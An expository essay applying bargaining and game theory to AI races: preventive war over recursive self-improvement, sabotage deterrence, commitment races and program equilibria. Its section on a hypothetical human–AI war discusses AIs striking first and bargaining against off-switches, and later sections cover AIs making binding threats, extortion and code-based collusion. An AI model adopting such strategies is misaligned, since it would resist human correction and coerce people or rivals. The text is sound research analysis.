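In the last row, both states value next year's pie at 0.97 times this year's. Powell's test, which compares one year with the next, still predicts no war. But small losses add up over twenty years, and patient states care about the later ones. Patience therefore makes an attack more attractive here, although it helped Fudenberg and Koh's firms restrain themselves. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) proves more generally that slow but persistent shifts can cause war, sometimes only after a delay.

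How fast a shift in power must be to break a bargain therefore depends on how far ahead the two sides look. If recursive self-improvement (RSI) compressed decades of change into a year or two, even fairly impatient governments would have reason to worry.

The rising state also has a reason to slow down. In the example, it gets 18% if it rises suddenly and provokes a war, but 28% if it spreads the same rise over twenty years. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength, and that this is why European powers once let their rivals make compensating gains. A speed limit on RSI could likewise benefit the leader, if its rivals could see that it was working.

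### First strikes and the sources of power

Powell shows that the same mechanism explains two other kinds of war. One arises when striking first brings an advantage. In the $100 example, suppose whichever state attacks first raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Attacking first is then worth $75 − $20 = $55, and no division of the $100 gives both states that much. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. A state can therefore be tempted to attack pre-emptively even if it faces no long-term decline.

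Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been enough to cause a war. European leaders thought this advantage was very large in July 1914, but even then it became a concern only late in the crisis. Fearon thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

The other kind of war arises when the disputed thing is a source of power, such as the Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel. Whoever gives it up will be weaker in the next negotiation. Small concessions needn't lead to war, because each changes the balance only slightly. In Powell's version, if war destroys a tenth of the pie and the states are very patient, a single concession must shift the chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points to make war certain. Advanced chips could raise the same problem. A state that gave up a few each year might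 keep bargaining, but it might fight rather than give up the cluster its next model depended on.

Powell also drops the assumption that each state acts as a single player. Suppose two equally strong states can settle on any split that gives each at least 45%. The party governing one of them gets three-quarters of its state's share if it stays in office and a quarter if it doesn't. Its chance of staying in office is 50% if it makes peace and 80% if it fights and wins. The party would choose peace only if its state got at least 58.5%, but the other state will concede at most 55%. A government that expects voters to punish it for falling behind in AI could likewise prefer a confrontation that is bad for its country.

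### Hidden investments and attacks on suspicion

So far we have assumed that power shifts by itself, as it does when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state chooses to make. They find that if rivals can see the decision, the threat of a preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. If rivals can't see it, a state may be tempted to invest secretly and present them with the finished capability, and they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

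Suppose the weaker state in the example can choose whether to start the project that would cut its rival's chance of winning from 80% to 40%. The project costs nothing, and the weaker state sets the terms of any deal. Without the project, it gets 28% of the total value. If the project is open or the rival discovers it in time, the rival attacks and the weaker state gets 18%. If the project stays secret and succeeds, the weaker state gets 60%. It therefore expects to gain from starting the project in secret unless the rival has at least a 76% chance of discovering it in time.

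The stronger state has to act on suspicion. Even if it received all of this year's pie, it would attack if it thought a secret project was more than about 9% likely. If it could expect the best believable terms afterwards, it would wait until the probability reached 36%. If it attacked whenever the probability was just over 9%, there would be no secret project in about nine out of ten cases.

Self-improvement is an investment of this kind, and it is hard to monitor because it may need no new data centres. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so similar that inspectors would have to pry into both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form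 a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. This might help to limit weapons, but it would do less to reveal RSI, which can take place entirely inside a civilian company.

### Would states attack to stop a rival's AI?

A rival's progress in AI is a reason for war only if it threatens a large shift in power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a side that automated AI research could use its growing lead to interfere with rivals' AI projects and then build up an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. It also points out that if the United States lost control of a superintelligence, China would be no better off than under American domination. So even if China fully believed a promise to share the benefits, it would still have a reason to stop the American project.

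Root adds several such pressures to a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Repeated play, possible pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that follow from AI breakthroughs all make the rivalry less stable. Repeated play usually gives rivals a chance to reward restraint, so its effect here is a reason not to rely on it when one side may soon be much stronger. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

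Thirty years after *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon doubts that AI would shift power between nuclear states that much. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with far better AI could not be sure of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons or stopping every missile. The attacker could never rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep their controls off computer networks. Conquest would therefore remain too dangerous, however rich or well armed the leading state became.

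This argument greatly weakens the case for a preventive war over survival. It applies less well to the bargains short of conquest that worry a declining state in Fearon's own theory. A country that cannot be invaded may still have to accept bad terms on trade, technology or the fate of its allies.

Leaders also act on beliefs that may be wrong. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a state might attack because it feared an AI-enabled first strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Computer scientists and generals who correctly thought the danger was exaggerated would still have to convince the rival's government.

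Two other contributors disagree about whether reaching advanced AI quickly would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security. In the bargaining model, a quick transition leaves less time for misunderstandings, but a rapid shift that everyone can foresee makes an attack worthwhile. Kreps's proposal would therefore be safest if openness also convinced rivals that the leader would not gain much power over them.

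### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of preventive action to keep the peace. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying.

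The proposal relies on the same logic as the open investment in the example, where the weaker state would get 28% by forgoing the project and 18% by pursuing it and provoking an attack. As in the example, deterrence works only if rivals can see the project in time to act and the state behind it believes that they would.

Mazarr, of RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat would not be credible, that no obvious threshold separates a project rivals should tolerate from one they should stop, and that intelligence about such projects is unreliable.

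The threshold is a particular problem for recursive self-improvement because AI takes over research a little at a time. When power shifted in twenty yearly steps, no single step justified a war. States could agree on a red line, as Conitzer suggests, but they would still have to detect when someone crossed it. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less about a company's progress than METR did at Anthropic.

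The threat's credibility depends on the risks of carrying it out. Suppose successful sabotage would preserve the declining state's 72% in the example, doing nothing would leave it with 51%, and escalation to a catastrophic war would leave it with nothing. The state should then attempt sabotage only if it thinks the chance of such escalation is below about 29%. It might accept that risk to stop a sudden leap, but would be unlikely to do so to stop one more small step.

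A threat of sabotage is more credible when the attack seems likely to destroy little, but this also makes peace more fragile. Under the best credible peace terms, a war that destroys a tenth of what is at stake is worth fighting only if the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 80% to below 65%. If an equally effective attack destroyed only a hundredth, a drop of just over 3 points would be enough. Covert action also weakens the threat of retaliation because, as Mueller notes, the victim may not know whom to punish.

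Mueller lists three ways to discourage an attack on an AI project: protect it so that attacks fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure rivals and share benefits so that they have less reason to attack. But if a state protects its project by moving data centres out of reach, a rival that hopes to stop the project has to act before the move is complete. Reassurance doesn't create such a deadline, but it depends on promises that the leading state may later be strong enough to break.

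Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States focus on becoming more resilient, whatever course AI takes. Mazarr likewise prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. In the bargaining model, resilience makes a deal possible by making the shift in power smaller. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 80% to 70%, the best believable peace would give it about 76%, more than it could get by fighting. The rising state would still have to be fairly generous, because if it kept all the gains, peace would give the declining state only 67%, and the declining state would attack.

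### People and AI systems as the two sides

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to a hypothetical conflict between people and AI systems. Goldstein assumes the AIs have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain.

People would be the declining side. AI systems become more capable as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and might one day improve themselves. People might therefore want to attack while they could still win, and the AIs could foresee this and strike first.

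Goldstein argues that the speed of the shift would make matters worse, partly because people would have little time to find allies or negotiate. They would also have trouble estimating their chances, because test scores don't translate into odds of victory, the two sides have never fought, and people may refuse to believe that AI could be a serious opponent. In Fearon's terms, the conflict would combine private information with a commitment problem.

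Some of the most obvious bargains would themselves shift power. Letting AIs improve themselves would make them stronger, while accepting an off-switch would make them weaker. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift power to some degree. Powell's analysis of territory suggests, more hopefully, that the two sides could keep bargaining if each permitted improvement was small enough. Goldstein's proposal to cap increases in AI capabilities would help keep each improvement small, though sudden jumps in ability would make such a cap hard to set.

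The two sides might also find it hard to limit a war once it began. Human enemies have often respected obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. But AIs may have no cities or civilians for an enemy to spare in return. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a Stag Hunt. With the payoffs in the paper, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so.

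Unlike a declining state facing a rival, humanity can for now control how fast its opponent rises, because people decide whether to build more capable AI. It could avoid the dangerous shift in power by not creating it. But no single developer can prevent the shift for everyone, and the pressure on companies to race could produce one that humanity as a whole would never have chosen. Goldstein's argument is therefore a reason to control the speed of RSI early. It gives little evidence that an AI rebellion is likely, because it assumes that the AIs have hostile goals and enough power to act on them.

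### Why a shift may pass without war

Nations often rise and fall, and *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* points out that large shifts in power do not always lead to war. Competing countries may also cooperate in ways that a war would ruin. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower wrote that the United States might have to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment" if deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely proved too expensive. Powell cites the letter as evidence that leaders do weigh preventive war. But the United States did not attack, although the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing quickly.

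The historian A. J. P. Taylor went to the other extreme, claiming that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if this is true, it leaves out the shifts in power that passed peacefully, so it doesn't show how often a rising power provokes an attack. The most famous case isn't clear-cut either. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, but at first they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

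The destruction war causes also discourages attacks, though less reliably than one might expect. In the example of the sudden fall from 80% to 40%, if war destroys half the pie, the declining state gets only 40% by fighting, while the best believable peace would give it 73%. But if the rising state sets the terms, it can exploit its rival's reluctance to fight and leave it with only 28%, so the declining state would still attack. It would accept the rising state's terms only if war destroyed more than about 77% of the pie. A nuclear war might well be that destructive, but covert sabotage would not be unless it escalated.

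Uncertainty about the future can preserve peace too. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that use past and present capabilities to estimate how power will shift, whereas standard models assume they already know. Commitment problems still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than the standard models predict, because a state that is unsure whether it will decline has less reason to accept the certain losses of fighting. This applies well to AI now, since even close observers disagree about whether automated research will keep accelerating.

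That protection would weaken as the evidence improved. A government that learned a rival had closed the research loop might have only months while it still had a good chance of stopping the project. Past great powers usually had years to watch a rival's factories and armies grow and to adjust their demands.

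## The race to commit first

The bargains in the previous section failed because a rising state could not bind itself to be generous later. A player that can make binding commitments avoids that problem, but it can also commit to a greedy demand and leave its rival to accept the remainder. Each side therefore wants to commit first. In this *commitment race*, each tries to make the other adapt, rather than to pre-empt the other for a prize.

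### How losing an option can help

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this but would take $16,000 if no better offer came. The buyer makes a legally binding bet of $5,000 with a third person that the buyer will not pay more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to them. Once the seller learns of the bet, the seller can only sell for $16,000 or not sell to this buyer at all.

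The trick fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet or can undo it. Schelling noted that the seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 if they refuse, which would leave them with nothing.

The standard example of such a contest is *Chicken*, named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other until one swerves. In the version below, A and B are AI systems in a dispute, and each can hold firm or yield.

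| | B holds firm | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds firm** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Each side does best by doing the opposite of the other, so there is one equilibrium in which A yields and another in which B does. A driver who visibly cannot stop or turn gets the equilibrium they prefer, because the other driver must then swerve or crash. Schelling borrowed the term "last clear chance" from accident law to describe this tactic, which leaves the other side with the final opportunity to avoid the collision.

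### When it is better to lead, and when to follow

Economists call a game in which one player commits visibly before the other a *Stackelberg game*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied competing firms in the 1930s. The leader must be unable to go back on its choice, and the follower must see that choice before making its own. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this example, with the leader's payoff first:

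| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so both get 1. If the leader can bind itself to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. The leader gains by committing to a choice it would otherwise never make. Announcing Down without a binding commitment achieves nothing, because the follower knows the leader would still prefer to switch to Up.

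The leader can do better still by committing to a lottery with a 51% chance of Down. Right is still the follower's best reply, and the leader now expects 2.49. The follower's expected payoff drops to 0.51, compared with 1 when nobody could commit. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) shows exactly when, in a game where each player has two choices, a leader can push the follower's payoff below what it gets in every ordinary equilibrium.

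Committing first can also be a disadvantage. If a penalty kicker visibly commits to the left corner, the goalkeeper can dive that way. Committing to choose the corner by coin toss does no harm, because the goalkeeper learns only the odds.

Competing companies can face either situation. Suppose two companies each choose how much to produce, at a cost of 2 per unit, and the price is 14 minus their total output. If they choose simultaneously, each earns 16. If one commits first, it produces more and earns 18, while the other cuts back and earns 9. Now suppose they choose prices instead, production costs nothing, and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they choose simultaneously, each earns 32. If one commits first, it earns 32.1 and the other earns 33.2, because the other can undercut a price the first can no longer change.

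Both results fit a theorem in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010). Under fairly general conditions, when two identical firms compete, the follower gets either more than the leader or less than it would have got if both had moved at the same time. Identical rivals therefore either both want to lead or both want to follow.

For companies or states deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI), the value of committing first depends on which game they are in. In the Stag Hunt, a side that visibly commits to restraint removes its rival's only reason to race, and both gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same commitment lets the rival gain by racing alone, unless the commitment is conditional on what the rival does. In Chicken, the first side to commit to starting RSI can make the other hold back.

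### Why agents might commit too early

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that such contests could end in disaster for AI systems that can modify themselves. The argument is about "consequentialists", which Kokotajlo defines more narrowly than philosophers usually do, as agents that choose among their options solely by expected consequences, regardless of how those options came about.

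Kokotajlo calls consequentialists both "cowards" and "bullies". When they learn that a rival has bound itself to an unfair demand, they give in if fighting would be worse, even if the rival made the commitment purely to exploit them. They also make threats themselves whenever they expect a victim to give in and not retaliate.

Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit before it learns of a rival's commitment that would make it give in. But an agent that avoids learning about its rivals, or hurries to commit before they do, understands its situation less well. All the agents would benefit if everyone studied the world and one another before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. As a result, they are likely to commit too early, and their commitments may be incompatible.

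In this argument, who commits "first" depends on what each agent has learned when it commits, and only loosely on clock time. Schelling described two people who bargain by letter and are bound as soon as they sign. Suppose the seller signs a demand for $19,000 on Monday, and the buyer signs an offer of $16,000 on Wednesday, before the seller's letter arrives. The seller's commitment had no influence on the buyer, who didn't know about it. Both are bound to incompatible prices, so there is no sale. Schelling added that someone known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because no message can deter that person from committing.

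An agent can also adapt to a commitment that it only predicts. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe a game of Chicken in which one driver, the predictor, moves first but knows exactly how the other driver, Alice, will respond. If Alice would hold firm whatever she saw, the predictor yields. Alice is the leader even though she moves second, because the predictor has adapted to her policy.

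Alice needs a good reason to believe that the predictor can foresee her policy. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, points out that two drivers who both reason as if they were moving first will both drive straight ahead and crash. Letting them inspect each other's reasoning might not help. Gibbard imagines two robots that can read each other's programs and must each jump on one foot at the same moment. One wins if their feet match, and the other wins if they differ. They can't both predict each other in time, because then both would win. So an agent with complete access to a rival's code may still be unable to learn what the rival will do.

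Agents can clash even if none means to exploit anyone. *The Commitment Races problem* imagines two AIs that each resolve, early on, to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, while the other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* as its threshold. Both are respectable definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

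Suppose the AIs must divide 100 computers. A can use all of them, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, two-thirds of what each can use. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, each sees the other as a bully. Kokotajlo's two AIs discover their disagreement years later, when neither can back down, and end up in all-out war.

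### Chicken when either side can bind itself

Suppose each AI in the Chicken table can bind itself to hold firm before it sees what the other has done. If only one does so, the other finds out and yields, so the committed AI gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do, they clash and each gets 0. If neither does, they talk and both yield, so each gets 3.

Let *b* be the probability that B binds itself. A's expected payoff is 4(1 − *b*) if it binds itself too, and *b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b* if it waits. These are equal when *b* is 1/2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each AI binds itself half the time, and they clash a quarter of the time. Each has an expected payoff of 2, although both would receive 3 if neither could bind itself.

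It is optimistic to assume that two unbound AIs will both yield. If they instead play an ordinary game of Chicken, in which each holds firm half the time, waiting becomes less attractive. Each AI then binds itself two-thirds of the time, and its expected payoff is only 1.33.

More destructive clashes make commitment rarer. If each AI loses 10 in a clash and the other payoffs stay the same, each binds itself only one time in twelve, and they clash less than 1% of the time. Each now expects 2.83, more than when a clash was harmless. This result depends on each AI correctly estimating how likely the other is to commit. Suppose each thinks there is only a 5% chance that its rival will. Binding itself then seems to be worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.3, and waiting only 2.9, so both bind themselves and lose 10. Rivals that commit early, before they know much about each other, are especially likely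 to make this mistake.

Differences between the players may determine which one commits first. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1996) studied two firms that can each commit to an output or wait and respond. They credit Schelling with observing that a player may hold back for fear that both will commit, since that can cause a costly "Stackelberg war".

Suppose the market price is again 14 minus total output, but one firm produces at a cost of 2 per unit and the other at 4. If each firm can only wait or commit to the output a leader would choose, the low-cost firm should commit if it is at least 77% sure that its rival will wait. The high-cost firm must be 88% sure, because it gains less by leading and makes a loss if both commit. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that the firms will settle on the less risky equilibrium, in which the low-cost firm leads. Evenly matched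 AI developers have no such cost difference to determine who leads, and rivals that keep their costs secret may not know who has the advantage.

### What self-improvement adds

People find it hard to bind themselves completely. Schelling's examples include union officials who stir up their members so that the officials themselves can't accept a lower wage, and American negotiators bound by a law that Congress won't meet in time to change. These methods take effort, and the other side may doubt that they will hold. By contrast, *The Commitment Races problem* suggests that an AI could "just alter the code" to make a devastating commitment.

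An AI that can make credible commitments could use them to earn trust. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI that binds itself to erase any private information it receives. The same report warns that credible commitments could also enable extortion and prevent people from stepping in when the stakes are high. People could also use AI agents to carry out their own commitments, including ones with complicated conditions. A state might make a threat of sabotage against a rival more believable by having an automated system carry it out. But if the two states disagreed about where the red line was, the system might attack when neither leader wanted it to.

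For today's AI systems, altering the code is harder than it sounds. An AI that can't find a learned goal among its parameters can't easily fix that goal in place, and a rival would have trouble checking that it had done so. An AI could more easily hand control of money or weapons to a simple program that it cannot override, but the rival would still have to believe that the program was in control.

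The other danger is that an AI may be able to make binding commitments before it has learned when to make them. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she could not have carried it out. An AI that is still improving itself might be able to carry out an equally foolish threat, and its wiser successor would inherit the commitment.

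### Refusing to reward bullies

A common reply is that a sensible agent would refuse to be exploited. It could demand a fair share and reject unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, B thinks 50 each is fair, and A demands 80. If B accepts with 60% probability, A expects 48, less than the 50 it would get by demanding half. B expects only 12, instead of the 20 it would get by always accepting, but it takes this loss to remove A's reason for making such demands.

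This works if A knows B's policy and responds to it. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, asks why B should be confident that A will, since B itself refuses to adapt to A's demand for fear of being exploited. If A reasons the same way, it will choose its demand according to what it expects from rivals in general. Suppose A believes that some rivals always give in and the rest respond as B does. If it thinks that more than one rival in sixteen always gives in, it expects more from demanding 80 than from demanding 50. If B accepted only 30% of the time, A would have to believe that almost half of its rivals always give in before demanding 80 looked better. But if A made the demand anyway, B could expect only 6.

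DiGiovanni concludes that the policy solves the whole problem only if everyone adopts it. Even then, they would need similar ideas of fairness. In the example of the 100 computers, B would reject A's demand for 67 at least a quarter of the time, although A sincerely considered it fair. Very capable agents may agree on the best way to predict the weather, but the best way to bargain depends on which rivals an agent expects to meet, and different AIs may have met different rivals.

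This is a good reply to the claim that capable AIs will certainly avoid such conflicts, though it doesn't show that conflicts are likely. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands are safer because more rivals will accept them, and evolution tends to favour agents with a sense of fairness.

A fallback procedure could make disagreements less damaging. After a rejected demand, each side could make a series of offers that are slightly worse for both, until they meet at a bargain that is wasteful but still better than fighting. Both sides must agree to use the procedure, but an AI that expects its rival to back down may refuse, because the rival will make bolder demands once it no longer risks war.

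### Leaving room for second thoughts

Alice's refusal to yield in the game against the predictor is an example of *updatelessness*. An updateless agent follows the plan that would have been best to adopt at the start, even if it later learns something that would tempt it to deviate. Alice would like to swerve once she sees the predictor driving straight at her. But if she were the kind of driver who swerved, the predictor would have foreseen it and driven straight.

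Her plan is dangerous if she has overlooked something. In the version by Macé and colleagues, Alice gets 0 if she holds firm and the other driver yields, −1 if she yields to a driver who holds firm, and −10 in a crash. Suppose it has never occurred to her that some drivers hold firm whatever she does. A *closed-minded* updateless Alice sticks to her plan even when she meets such a driver, so they crash.

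An *open-minded* Alice reconsiders her plan when a driver she expected to yield does not. She realises that reckless drivers exist and asks what plan she should have adopted at the start had she known. If she decides that she should have put the chance of meeting one at 50%, the plan of always holding firm would have been worth −5, and the plan of yielding to firm drivers −1. She therefore yields, as she would at any probability above 10%.

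An ordinary predictor can exploit this. It knows that if it holds firm, Alice will think of reckless drivers and yield, so it holds firm and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that reconsiders only when nobody could exploit it by making it do so, but in this game that version crashes into reckless drivers. They show that no version can both always avoid exploitation and always follow the plan that looks best given what it now knows. They prefer the version that others can sometimes exploit.

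An AI can adopt open-mindedness by itself, and doing so may prevent some accidents even if the other side remains closed-minded. If B didn't know about the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when it decided to punish anyone who took more than 50 computers, an open-minded B could revise that decision when it met A. But B couldn't rely on A to be equally flexible, and might have to make all the concessions.

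Open-mindedness helps less if both AIs knew about both definitions of fairness and each chose the one that suited it, because neither has overlooked anything. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands to protect their bargaining power are again playing an ordinary game of Chicken. Each has a reason to hold firm if it expected the other to yield.

### Committing before looking

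In April 2025, an online essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be under no real time pressure. It could think for as long as it liked and choose its commitment before examining its rivals, so a rival's threat would come too late to influence that choice. Each side would know that the other was also choosing blindly, so each would pick a demand likely to be compatible with the other's.

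The essay also proposes a way to limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% its own share falls below 51%. Each punishment reduces the other side's share and so triggers more punishment, but the process stops when both sides have 47%. Without the extra punishment, a player could demand 70% at no risk to itself, because it would still keep 49% if the demand failed.

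The damage grows quickly with the size of the overlap. Under the same rule, two sides that each demanded 60% would each end up with 20%, and two that each demanded two-thirds would destroy the whole pie. The scheme therefore works well only if both sides adopt it and make similar guesses about what is fair. It fails if either side answers any overlap with all-out war.

The essay's author soon began to doubt whether an AI could avoid accidentally imagining its rivals too accurately. A few days later, the author added a note describing a "potentially fatal flaw". An AI could gain by adding an exception to its policy, to give in to any rival that bound itself without knowing about the exception. This saves the AI from fighting such rivals, and it can't encourage them because the exception excludes any rival it influenced. But if AIs add this exception, a rival that blindly binds itself to a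 huge demand wins after all. The author still thinks the graded punishments could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster, which is a much weaker claim than the title makes.

### Reputation

People expect to meet again, so they rarely get into such contests. Kokotajlo accepts that even a pure consequentialist would refuse to give a school bully its lunch money if giving in would invite more bullying. An agent can build a reputation for refusing without its rivals' agreement, but the rivals have to notice what it does and care about future encounters.

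Suppose an AI repeatedly plays the Chicken game in the table, each time against an opponent who can bind itself first. If the AI yields, it gets 1 now and 1 in every later game. If it refuses, it gets 0 now, but later opponents stop binding themselves against it, and it gets 3 each time. Refusing is worthwhile if the AI values each game more than a third as much as the one before. If a clash gives it -10 rather than 0, the threshold rises to about 85%, so only a patient AI would refuse.

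Reputation can also make commitments more believable. Schelling observed that a union that deals with many employers can refuse to compromise with one because the others are watching. An employer that deals with no other union can't make the same claim. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices for AI agents, notes that reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players, and can sustain wasteful delays in bargaining. Two sides protecting their reputations for stubbornness may both hold out for a long time.

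Companies and states deal with one another constantly, so reputation should restrain them fairly well in everyday disputes. Kokotajlo doubts that it would restrain advanced AIs as effectively, partly because their threats could be more devastating and partly because they may not expect to coexist with other powerful agents who would punish weakness. The size of the threat matters most, because if losing a single clash would destroy an AI, it would have no later games in which to benefit from a reputation for refusing to yield.

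## Conditional commitments and successors that may not honour them

In a commitment race, each side binds itself regardless of what the other has promised. A *conditional commitment* takes effect only if the other side makes a suitable commitment too. Contracts work this way, because neither party owes anything until both have signed. Shops make a similar commitment when they promise to match competitors' prices. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that such promises can let every seller charge what a monopolist would, so a commitment that helps the players may harm everyone else.

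Companies and states usually need courts, treaties or inspectors to support conditional commitments. AI systems might be able to support them more exactly by showing each other the code that will determine their decisions.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate by holding back or to defect by racing. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with A's first:

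| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so both defect. Now suppose each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then makes the choice. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player can gain by switching to a different one.

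One such equilibrium uses a program that *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces back to 1984. The program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both sides submit it, both cooperate and each gets 3. A would get 4 by defecting while B cooperated, but if A submits any other program, B's program defects, and A gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. A therefore can't do better than 3 by switching programs, and neither can B.

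Conditional commitments work even if the two sides meet only once and no court can punish them. But each side must know that the program it reads is the one the other side will run.

The equilibrium is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. AI systems from different companies would have very different code even if they were all designed to cooperate.

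### Programs that predict each other

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It could run the other program and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) avoids an endless chain of simulations with a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain, which is 100 steps long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both sides cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

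A player that always defects against this program gets 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, the program could cooperate unconditionally up to two-thirds of the time without giving its opponent a reason to defect. A small probability is better because the program then loses almost nothing against a defector. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs treat any two opponents that behave alike in the same way, so a stray comment in an opponent's code no longer affects how they respond.

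*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) instead uses a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other as long as they search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to need the other to finish its proof first. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) confirm this with computer-checked proofs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

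This cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, which, as discussed earlier, also makes it hard for an AI to trust its successors. The statement "if there is a proof that this program cooperates with its copy, then it does" is true by design, because the program cooperates when it finds such a proof. By Löb's theorem, such a proof must then exist. Because the proof system proves only true statements, no rival can trick the program into cooperating when the rival does not.

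If a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, two copies of it both defect, because the same reasoning now produces a proof of defection. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that it cooperates with the more cautious program, which defects against it. A commitment can therefore do worse than a more cautious one even though it sounds more trusting.

Programs of different designs can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's simulating program and the cautious proof-searching one cooperate with each other.

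### Many possible bargains

Conditional commitments can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that programs can turn any achievable pair of payoffs into an equilibrium, provided each side gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In 2010 the economist Ehud Kalai and three co-authors proved a similar result for conditional commitments in general. Economists call such results *folk theorems*.

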